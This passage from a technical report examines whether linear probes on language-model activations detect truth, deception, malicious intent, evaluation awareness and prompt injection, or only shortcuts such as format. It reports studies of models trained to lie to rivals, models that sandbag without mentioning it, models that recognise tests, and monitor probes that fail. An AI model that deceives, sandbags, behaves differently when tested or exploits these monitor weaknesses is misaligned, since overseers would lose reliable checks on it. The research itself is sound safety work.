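| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney, follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski and colleagues, new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

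On their own prompts, the four earlier probes in the table look about equally good. When both answers have the same persona prompt, two of them fall below chance. All four usually rank a wrong answer that follows instructions above the correct one. Three of the other four earlier probes do the same, and the last ranks answers backwards in several tests. In ordinary training data, the true answer usually also follows instructions, and these probes seem to have learned to detect instruction-following to a considerable degree.

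The new probe differs mainly in its training data, which adds questions where the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, and labels both possible answers by whether they are factually correct. This data was designed to separate factual correctness from compliance, so the probe's perfect score on the compliance test is not surprising. The persona result is better evidence, because the probe was never trained on personas.

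Even so, passing tests against known rival properties doesn't rule out unknown ones. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney's probe was almost perfect on the compliance test and on two others that separated truth from likely text and from a character's private beliefs. But it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. Some other property must have been responsible, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know which.

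### Two meanings of honesty

The training labels in this study conflict with those in Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted collection. The table shows what each labelling rule implies.

| Statement | Prompt calls for | Label by factual truth | Label by expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | truth | honest | honest |
| False | truth | lie | lie |
| True | falsehood | honest | lie |
| False | falsehood | lie | honest |

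The new probe learned the rule based on factual truth, and Ying and colleagues' joint probe learned the one based on expectation. A perfect detector of factual truth would have an AUROC of 0 on the expectation-inverted collection, because it would rank every pair backwards. The score of 0.55 therefore suggests that probes trained on ordinary statements pick up some of each property, rather than simply failing to detect truth. The joint probe does well on that collection, so it isn't detecting factual truth.

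Both studies used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the same model's activations seem to support both rules. The formula for negation explains how, if p now stands for whether the prompt calls for truth or falsehood. A probe along g follows factual truth, while a probe along q follows expectation. If no prompt in the training data calls for a falsehood, the two rules agree on every example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this "perfect aliasing".

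### Exclusive-or features

A statement fails to match what the prompt calls for if it is false or the prompt calls for a falsehood, but not both. This is an exclusive-or (XOR) of two properties. Marks and Tegmark's "close association" between a city and a country has the same structure, with negation in place of the prompt.

Language models may represent many such combinations, including useless ones. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on an online research forum, describes an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B. Each input was a statement about a city with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of it, and half of the statements contained "not". A linear probe learned to detect inputs that had either "Alice" or "not" but not both, although it is hard to see why a model would need this property. When the model's weights were shuffled, the probe did no better than the 75 per cent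 accuracy that a probe can reach by detecting "Alice", "not" or both, so the original result isn't just an accident of having many dimensions.

Because of this, a direction can match the concept in every training collection and reverse in a new one. Suppose a developer has ten collections of true and false statements, and no prompt in any of them calls for a falsehood. The developer checks whether the type of prompt predicts the label and finds that it doesn't, because the type of prompt never changes. But the exclusive-or of "false" and "the prompt calls for a falsehood" is the same as "false" in all ten collections. It therefore has the same correlation with the label as the concept, keeps all its weight when any one collection is left out, and passes every leave-one-dataset-out test. In an eleventh collection, where every prompt calls for a falsehood, it is the same as "true".

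How much harm this does depends on how strongly the model represents the combination. If truth moves the activations by a distance α, the exclusive-or moves them by β, and the two directions are at right angles, a difference-of-means probe keeps a fraction

(α² − β²) / (α² + β²)

of the gap between its average scores for true and false statements. If β is half of α, the gap shrinks to 60 per cent of its former size. If they are equal it disappears, and if β is larger the ranking reverses.

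If exclusive-or features were always as strong as simple ones, probe accuracy would drop to chance whenever any constant property of the training data changed. It usually doesn't, so most of these features must be weak. In the LLaMA experiment, "Alice" and "not" appeared in the top three directions of variation in the activations, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth onwards. One commenter on the post suggests that exclusive-ors arise because the model computes each feature slightly differently when another is present. Another argues that the problem is an ordinary spurious correlation, and that combinations of many features should be rarer and weaker than combinations of two.

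According to the post, the most peculiar combinations probably matter little, but a developer cannot control for all of them by collecting more data. If 20 properties never vary in the training data, there are 20 ways to combine truth with one of them and more than a million ways to combine it with some subset of them.

The same experiment suggests that properties that are constant in the training data differ greatly in how much they affect a probe when they change. A truth probe trained only on statements that began with "Alice:" worked well on statements that began with "Bob:", but one trained only on statements without "not" did much worse on statements with it. Neither property varied during training, so the training data could not have shown which would cause trouble.

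## Prompts that vary the concept and the shortcut separately

An exclusive-or feature can be mistaken for the concept only because some property never changes in the training data. A developer who knows which property that is can vary it independently of the concept. The simplest way is a two-by-two design, which has four kinds of prompt, or cells, one for each combination of concept present or absent and shortcut present or absent. The cells are as follows when the concept is malicious purpose and the shortcut is role-play format.

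| Cell | In the original data? | Flagged by a purpose probe? | Flagged by a format probe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious role-play | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless email | yes | no | no |
| Malicious email | no | yes | no |
| Harmless role-play | no | no | yes |

In the first two cells, purpose and format agree, so both probes are right. In the last two, the conflict cells, they disagree, so a probe that uses only format is always wrong. Its AUROC on the conflict cells is 0, and its accuracy is 50 per cent over all four cells when each has the same number of prompts.

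The missing cells also improve training. Write μ for the average activation in a cell, with M or H for malicious or harmless and R or E for role-play or email. A difference-of-means probe trained on the original data has w = μ_MR − μ_HE, which is the sum of two effects:

purpose effect = ½[(μ_MR − μ_HR) + (μ_ME − μ_HE)]

format effect = ½[(μ_MR − μ_ME) + (μ_HR − μ_HE)]

In the toy example at the start of the report, the purpose effect is (1, 0) and the format effect is (0, −3). Their sum is the faulty probe's direction, (1, −3). A probe trained on equal numbers of all four cells points along the purpose effect alone. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) uses the same decomposition and shows that any exclusive-or component cancels out of both effects.

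Even with equal numbers of prompts in every cell, logistic regression can still use format if format predicts the label among borderline prompts, as in the example from Kumar and colleagues. The cells therefore have to match in difficulty as well as in number, and the surest way to match them is to write each request in both formats.

### Why more collections cannot fill the gap

Suppose the developer adds ten more collections of malicious role-plays and ten more of harmless emails. The labels "malicious" and "role-play" still match on every prompt, so neither training nor leave-one-dataset-out testing can separate the two. One collection of harmless role-plays would be more informative than all twenty because the labels would differ on it.

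Statistical adjustment cannot separate a concept from a shortcut if the dataset never varies them separately. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, using 250 questions of each kind, with each kind drawn from its own benchmark. The probes identified both the kind of reasoning and the benchmark with 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then used regression to remove from the activations whatever could be predicted from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to 33.5 per cent, about chance, and they concluded that the probes had detected only format.

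This step can't support that conclusion. Removing the differences between benchmarks would have removed the concept too, as happened when Fomin projected out the directions that identify a source, so accuracy would have dropped to about chance whether or not the probe detected the concept. Sahoo and colleagues also ran a comparison using only the two benchmarks with four answer options. The probe was still almost perfect, since those benchmarks also differ in vocabulary and subject. Deductive and abductive questions written in the same style would be a better test.

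For malicious prompts, one of the missing cells, harmless content in attack-like phrasing, is easy to fill. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of attack prompts and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Their probes had been at least 98.6 per cent accurate on the original data but classified only 8 to 37 per cent of the rewritten prompts correctly, flagging most of these harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless requests to remove the attack-like phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The experiment did not include the other conflict cell, harmful content in ordinary phrasing.

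### Probes for recognising a test

The best-known use of a two-by-two design to test probes concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety tests will be misleading, so several groups have looked for signs of this ability in activations. The usual method compares benchmark questions with messages from real users. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, while users mostly write freely, so context and format vary together.

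In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied evaluation context and prompt format separately, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The usual two cells were evaluation prompts in benchmark format, which were real questions from three benchmarks, and deployment prompts in free form, which were first messages from ShareGPT, a set of user conversations. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For evaluation prompts in free form, Devbunova used the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark. She trained the standard probe on the usual two cells and the "paired" probe on all four. The last two columns give the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

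| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| ShareGPT messages | deployment | free-form | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | deployment | benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MuTual opening turns | evaluation | free-form | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The standard probe fails on both conflict cells, almost exactly as a pure format probe would. Its false-alarm rate was above 94 per cent at every layer reported. Length probably doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the ShareGPT messages. Formal language isn't the cause either, because the probe classified almost none of the user messages as evaluation when they were rewritten in an academic tone with the same layout.

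The evidence for Devbunova's conclusion that the paired probe learned the underlying concept is much weaker. Each cell comes from its own source or rewriting process, and the test prompts come from the same four sets as the training prompts. A probe could therefore score well by learning to recognise four kinds of text and which label goes with each. The labels also depend on where a prompt came from, which may not be visible in the prompt. For example, nothing in the first line of an everyday dialogue shows that it belongs to a benchmark.

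In the same study, Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, safety benchmarks written largely as free-form requests. These are evaluation prompts by the same standard that makes a MuTual line one. The paired probe classified 100 per cent of the MuTual lines as evaluation but none of the 920 prompts, so it probably learned to recognise text from MuTual.

Labels can follow the context more closely when experimenters have real deployment data. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses tasks collected from the UK AI Security Institute's own use of Claude Code, a coding agent. This makes it possible to distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the model's working environment. The study measures suspicion by prompting the model, but the same design would suit probes.

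### What is left of the earlier evidence

Much of the earlier evidence relies on one set of 400 test prompts. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it knew it was being tested. On the 400 prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They took this as evidence that the probe was not exploiting spurious correlations.

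Those two baselines were too weak. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier only on which words each of the 400 prompts contains, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. The "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests, so words like "choices" reveal which class a prompt belongs to. The comparison with the probe is unfair because the word classifier was trained on labels from the test set. Still, a high score on these prompts isn't enough to show that a probe detects awareness of a test rather than format. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that their probe misclassified users' maths questions as tests when the questions resembled benchmark problems.

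*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same 400 prompts to argue that the signal grows with model size. It measures the signal by the AUROC's distance from 0.5, so a probe that ranks the prompts backwards at 0.2 counts as much as one that ranks them correctly at 0.8. Noël found that correcting for the choice of each model's best layer lowered the trend's correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56. But the trend could also appear because larger models represent format more clearly.

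Noël's own experiment shows that such trends can depend on the choice of framing. Noël wrapped identical tasks in six framings that identify the task as an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary deployment, then built a probe from each of the 36 combinations. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Changing only the deployment framing moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

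Matching the training prompts does not rule out a shortcut if the test prompts are unmatched. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on 16 pairs of prompts that differ in framing, such as whether the model is talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. The probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models tested. However, the test compared user conversations with questions from the MASK benchmark, so the format of a prompt again coincided with whether it came from a user or an evaluation.

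These probe results therefore show that models represent differences between benchmark questions and user messages, but not whether they represent being tested. There is separate evidence that some models recognise tests. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

The answer may also depend on model size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their reasoning. In models below 5 billion parameters, layout and artificial-looking details made up more than 90 per cent of the stated reasons. Near 12 billion parameters, they made up about 60 per cent, and in most of the rest the model said it recognised a known benchmark or inferred the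 prompt's purpose. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but this shift is a reason not to extend Devbunova's result on an 8-billion-parameter model to much larger models.

### Perfect aliasing

Missing cells can also make a model seem to have lost information that it still has. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu shows this with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, and a user claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the code that links letters to bits changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the letter the model is about to produce.

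| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A developer might naturally train a truth probe on ally trials, where the model is honest. In those two rows, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe would be trained on the same data and have the same weights.

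On rival trials the labels are opposites. Take any two rival trials, one with a secret bit of 1 and one with a secret bit of 0. As a truth detector, the probe ranks the pair correctly if the first scores higher. As a detector of the prescribed answer, it ranks the pair correctly if the second scores higher. Exactly one of these holds, or each counts as half if the scores tie, so

AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

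This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model or the layer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave a false answer on every rival trial in the evaluation. Over three training runs, the final-layer probe fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and a new probe fitted to ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 for truth on the same activations. The first probe's low AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

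The final layer must contain some information about the secret bit beyond the prescribed answer and the user's role. Truth is the exclusive-or of those two, which no weighted sum of them can reproduce, so the mixed probe can't just be combining them. It also can't be the first probe with its sign reversed, since that would get the ally trials wrong.

A probe fitted on trials where the two labels are aliased can still follow truth. In a Mistral model that gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.969 for truth on rival trials. Even in the Gemma model, it was perfect at some earlier layers. But the ally trials can't show in advance which label the probe will follow.

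Some of the mixed probe's improvement over the ally-fitted probe could come from extra data, since it was trained on 700 trials and the ally-fitted probe on about 350, and Jayabahu did not repeat the comparison with equal numbers. Mixed fitting also needs labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

The most important limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than the model's belief. To test this, Jayabahu wrote a version where the model must infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model in this version deceived rivals reliably, so the main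 result is still untested for inferred facts.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Developers comparing a model under different prompts can train a new probe for each prompt or use one fixed probe for all of them. Jayabahu compared these approaches on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and leaving the model's weights unchanged.

Probes fitted separately to each version's ally trials had truth AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted to one reference version and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. In the most extreme case, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986. Both were applied to the same activations, so the difference came entirely from the probes and doesn't show that the instructions reversed the model's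 representation of truth.

The model's behaviour doesn't explain the low score either. It deceived 80.5 per cent of rivals under that version of the instruction and 80.3 per cent under another, where the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.998.

A frozen probe can score poorly even when the information is present. When Jayabahu applied a mixed probe trained on stated bits to inferred ones, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although probes refitted to the inferred bits reached 1.000. A low score can mean that the direction has moved, if the probe was frozen, or that the training labels were ambiguous, if it was refitted. Reporting both scores makes it easier to tell these problems apart.

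### Which rivals the design rules out

A crossed test supports claim (b) of a certificate, that the probe follows the concept rather than a named rival. The probe has to rank the conflict cells correctly. As Klein's example showed, its score should also stay about the same when only the rival changes.

The design cannot rule out shortcuts that nobody varied. If attackers pad both their emails and their role-plays with backstory, a probe that detects only length will pass in all four cells. A developer who suspects length can vary it separately too, but fully crossing 20 shortcuts with the concept requires 2²¹ cells, or about two million.

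Fortunately, the developer doesn't need to fill them all. Code the label Y and a rival R as +1 or −1, with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts. The exclusive-or feature is then Y × R, up to its sign, and the average of its product with the label is

E[Y · YR] = E[R]

since Y² is always 1. If R never varies, this is +1 or −1, and the feature is a perfect substitute for the concept. If R is equally often +1 and −1 regardless of the label, it is 0. The same holds for combinations of rivals if the developer flips a separate coin for each one when writing each prompt. A few thousand prompts can therefore break the link between the label and every combination of 20 listed rivals, at least approximately. Some combinations will be impossible to write, such as a one-line prompt with a long backstory.

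Some other rivals, such as a model's opinion of its own answers, can't be assigned at all. To test whether probes for correct answers really detect that opinion, Lu sampled many answers to maths and film questions, asked each model whether its answer was right, and kept the cases where it was fairly confident. The conflict cells were correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Directions fitted to correctness in one subject and tested on the other ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones in all eight comparisons, which covered four models.

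Separating the two effects did not make the correctness direction transfer between subjects. Even when fitted with self-judgement balanced out, it scored below chance in every case, while the self-judgement direction transferred in every model. These results cover only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, but they show that a probe can fail on a new collection even after a developer has separated the concept from its rival in the first. The developer therefore has to repeat the crossed test in each kind of collection that the certificate covers.

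### Artefacts in constructed prompts

Writing the prompts for the missing cells can introduce a new shortcut. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* gives the example of annotators who rewrite inference questions without negation but use another telltale pattern instead.

In Devbunova's study, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes added an "Answer:" field or a solution when it rewrote user messages as multiple-choice questions. The standard probe classified 55 to 70 per cent of the rewritten messages as evaluation with these additions, and 94 to 95 per cent without them. The unintended additions had hidden much of the effect, and in another study they could just as easily have created one. Wang and colleagues' paraphrases carry a similar risk, because some of the recovery in accuracy could be due to GPT-4o's style rather than to the loss of attack-like phrasing.

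An artefact does the most harm when it appears in only some of the cells. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the prompts in only one of Devbunova's four cells, so the model's style helps predict the label. Rewriting the prompts in all four cells the same way, including those that don't need it, would remove most of that signal.

Another option is to leave the text alone and add a framing sentence, as Noël did. This keeps the tasks identical, but the wording of the frame becomes a new shortcut. Two directions built from the same pair of framings and different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two built from different pairs of framings had a similarity of only 0.37, although every pair was meant to express the same contrast. Hundreds of tasks in one frame therefore amount to roughly one example of the concept, so each cell needs many wordings. Noël's fairly generous estimate is that ranking models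 reliably would take about nine wordings.

To check for artefacts, a developer can have different people, or a different model, rebuild all four cells from new material, and then test the frozen probe on them. Devbunova's paired probe has not been tested on a full second set, but the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts are in effect a second version of one cell, and the probe failed on every prompt.

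## Control probes and interventions on the model

Crossed prompts test a probe against alternative explanations the developer has thought of and can write into text. Other tests mostly keep the prompts unchanged. Some estimate how high a probe could score without the concept, by scrambling the labels or replacing the activations with plain text. Others change the activations during a run to test whether the model uses the direction the probe reads.

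### Random labels and selectivity

A probe with enough weights can learn a task whatever the model represents. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a second probe on meaningless labels. Their main task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the matching control task, each word is randomly assigned one of 45 labels and keeps it wherever it appears. No rule links words to labels, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

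On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point lead on parts of speech could therefore come from a greater capacity to memorise, which is one of the better arguments for keeping probes linear.

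*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions what control tasks measure. It describes a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests suggested that the probe itself contributed little. Each random label depends on the word, and activations carry information about which word the model is processing. A high control score can therefore come partly from the activations, even though control tasks assume that activations contain no information about the random labels.

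A probe can also have high selectivity while detecting a shortcut. In the email example, the faulty probe classifies every new office email and malicious role-play correctly. If the developer gives each prompt a random label instead, a probe trained on those labels will be right about half the time on new prompts. The faulty probe's selectivity is therefore 50 points, the most a balanced two-class task allows, even though it detects format. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, over-interprets high selectivity when it says that this indicates the activations genuinely encode the target property.

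Shuffling the real labels among the training prompts also fails to detect shortcuts tied to the real label, because a shuffle breaks the link between the label and every feature, shortcuts included. If a probe trained on shuffled labels scores near chance on new prompts, the original score was probably not due to memorised noise.

A more selective shuffle can detect a shortcut if the developer specifies it in advance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the success labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but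 removes any other link between the activations and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

A developer of malicious-prompt probes could shuffle labels within each prompt collection in the same way. On Fomin's benchmark, knowing only which collection a prompt came from gives an AUROC of about 0.97, so the main probe could beat a control probe that identified collections perfectly by only about 0.03. Shuffling would also change nothing in 11 of the 17 collections, because every prompt in each of them has the same label.

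### Baselines that see only the text

Another control is to compare the probe's score with that of a classifier trained without access to the model. The usual choice is a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a prompt and ignores their order. Most versions use TF-IDF weighting, which gives more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the data, and fit a logistic regression to the result. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for such classifiers on toxicity and jailbreak detection. A probe's AUROC of 0.95 on the same data is therefore within the range that a classifier can reach without a language model.

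*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it is more accurate than both a text classifier and a constant guess of the more common class. This is a sensible minimum, but a probe that only matches the text classifier may still have detected the concept. Words such as "toxin" are evidence of malicious purpose, and if a bag-of-words classifier scored perfectly by using them, a probe that detected purpose perfectly could only match it. A probe that beats a bag-of-words classifier may still be relying on shortcuts such as layout or word order, which a bag of words can't represent.

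The text baseline needs the same training data as the probe, because a matched test set can contain many textual cues that a classifier misses if it wasn't trained on matched pairs. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers trained on broad risk data had AUROCs of 0.976 to 0.987 on similar data, but only 0.535 to 0.567 on a set of matched pairs. When the training data included some matched pairs, TF-IDF and a small text-embedding model reached 0.865 to 0.955 across four such sets. On the original matched set, activation probes had no detectable advantage over these text classifiers.

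Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes and baselines on the same 1,600 queries to judge whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as making a booking. One text baseline used E5, a model that turns a whole sentence into a vector and so captures more meaning than word counts do. They also wrote 220 queries with misleading wording. For example, one query says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists, so the answer is in the query even though the title suggests a live database.

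| Classifier | All three judgements right, ordinary test (%) | All three right, misleading wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8 | 58.2–62.3 |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| E5 sentence embedding | 84.1 | 37.3 |
| Bag of words | 83.3 | 38.6 |

The probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 6–9 points to 20–24, so they must use something that these baselines don't capture. But the probes also lost about a third of their accuracy, perhaps partly because the queries were harder in other ways. Testing neutral versions of the same 220 queries would help settle this. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool.

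### An AUROC of 0.998 for a banner

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) shows how a probe can pass several of these controls and fail another. The probe is meant to detect prompt injection while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes both screenshots and text, performs tasks on web pages. In one attack, a banner with a malicious instruction appeared on the screenshot, and the probe separated these screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

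A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.492, so memorisation did not explain the original probe's score. A baseline that used only four numbers, such as prompt length and the step's position in the task, scored 0.614. Both results look reassuring. The researchers also tested the original probe on new screens that kept the banner's position, size, font and colour but changed its content.

| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean screens | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
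|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish malicious instructions from gibberish, scoring 0.489. It had mostly learned to detect text laid over a web page. With only 20 test tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that score runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so the probe may still have a modest ability to distinguish the two. The score of 0.718 also suggests some sensitivity to content, although there were only five different harmless instructions. The gibberish kept the punctuation and capitals of the attacks, so the probe might react to that style rather than to text in general.

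The four-number baseline beat the probe when the attack was in the page's underlying text or in a tool's output, with an AUROC of 1.000 on both against the probe's 0.705 and 0.771. That perfect score was guaranteed, because one of the four numbers is the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean prompt. A monitor in use would have no clean version to compare with. More worryingly, when Li and colleagues compared malicious insertions with harmless ones of roughly equal length, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.36, so it usually scored the harmless text higher.

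### Deleting the evidence

Researchers can remove the words that reveal the behaviour and test the probe on the remaining text, instead of training a separate text classifier. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* does this for sandbagging, sycophancy and biased answers, removing text such as system prompts that ask for the behaviour, or reasoning in which the model describes it. Filtering out these tokens cut the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

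This control catches shortcuts that consist of identifiable pieces of text, but not those that run through the whole prompt, such as an overall style. Deleting text can also remove the concept. In another experiment from 2026, a probe for whether a model believes it is being monitored had an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting the single tag that marked a conversation as monitored lowered the score to 0.50, while deleting a random span of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. The experimenter took this as proof that the probe had detected the tag rather than a belief, but if the tag was the model's only clue, deleting it would also have removed the belief, and even a perfect belief probe would have fallen to 0.50. Announcing the monitoring in different words would be a better test.

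*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* avoids part of this problem by using models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 when the textual evidence was left in, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74. The extra training may also have changed how the models represent the behaviour, so the missing text may not explain the whole difference. Whatever the cause, a sandbagging probe at 0.51 is useless on a model that sandbags without mentioning it, which is the case where a safety monitor is needed.

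### Ablation and steering

None of these controls can establish claim (c) of a certificate, that the model uses the direction. For that, researchers intervene. Let ŵ be the probe's direction scaled to length 1. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Steering adds a chosen amount instead:

h′ = h + αŵ

The researchers then run the rest of the model from h′ and compare its output with the original. If ablation changes the behaviour, the behaviour seems to depend on something along that direction. A change under steering shows that shifting the activation along the direction is enough to alter the behaviour. This is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction, because a large shift along a merely correlated direction can also move the activation across the boundary the model does use.

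In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from a model to compare what a probe can detect with what the model uses. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. For each grammatical property, they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used from BERT's representations, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the same label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

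| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction before (%) | After removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe found the starts of phrases far more accurately than a constant guess (59.3 per cent), yet removing this information did not harm word prediction. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal. The random control matters because BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 of them ruins word prediction.

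Removing random directions is an incomplete control, because random directions are no more likely than any others to carry correlated properties. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the model back the removed labels and retrained its final layer. This fully restored word prediction for parts of speech but recovered only 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so the removal had also taken out other information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma demonstrated the same danger with planted length, where repeated deletion ruined a classifier that had never used length.

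### One direction is not the whole concept

Removing many directions risks removing unrelated information, so many researchers ablate only the probe's direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that this usually fails to remove the information. If the model stores a second copy along another direction, a new probe can still detect it. Whether the model's behaviour changes depends on which copy it uses, so neither result shows whether the information is necessary for that behaviour.

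Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After ablation, a refitted probe recovered its original accuracy in every case checked. On that task and one about combining permutations, removing a single direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 per cent. Removing directions until probes failed, up to a limit of 100, reduced it by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4 per cent. A researcher who stopped after one direction would have wrongly concluded that the networks did not use information that their performance depended on.

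In one training run, 23 removals brought a fresh probe down to chance without reducing the network's performance. That is better evidence that the network does not need a linear form of the information at that layer, but a non-linear form may have survived. Information is harder to erase from larger models. In two pretrained models, only 4 of 16 attempts brought the probe down to chance by removing at most 256 directions. Refitting a probe after ablation takes very little compute, and a developer should do it before drawing any conclusion from the model's behaviour.

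The result can also depend on how the developer fits the probe. An independent necessity check from 2026 compared difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions for refusal and sycophancy. Steering worked in every case, but ablation often didn't. On Gemma-2, removing the difference-of-means direction for refusal increased refusals by 3 percentage points, while removing the logistic-regression direction reduced them. For sycophancy on Llama-3, removing the difference-of-means direction worked, but removing the logistic-regression direction had no effect.

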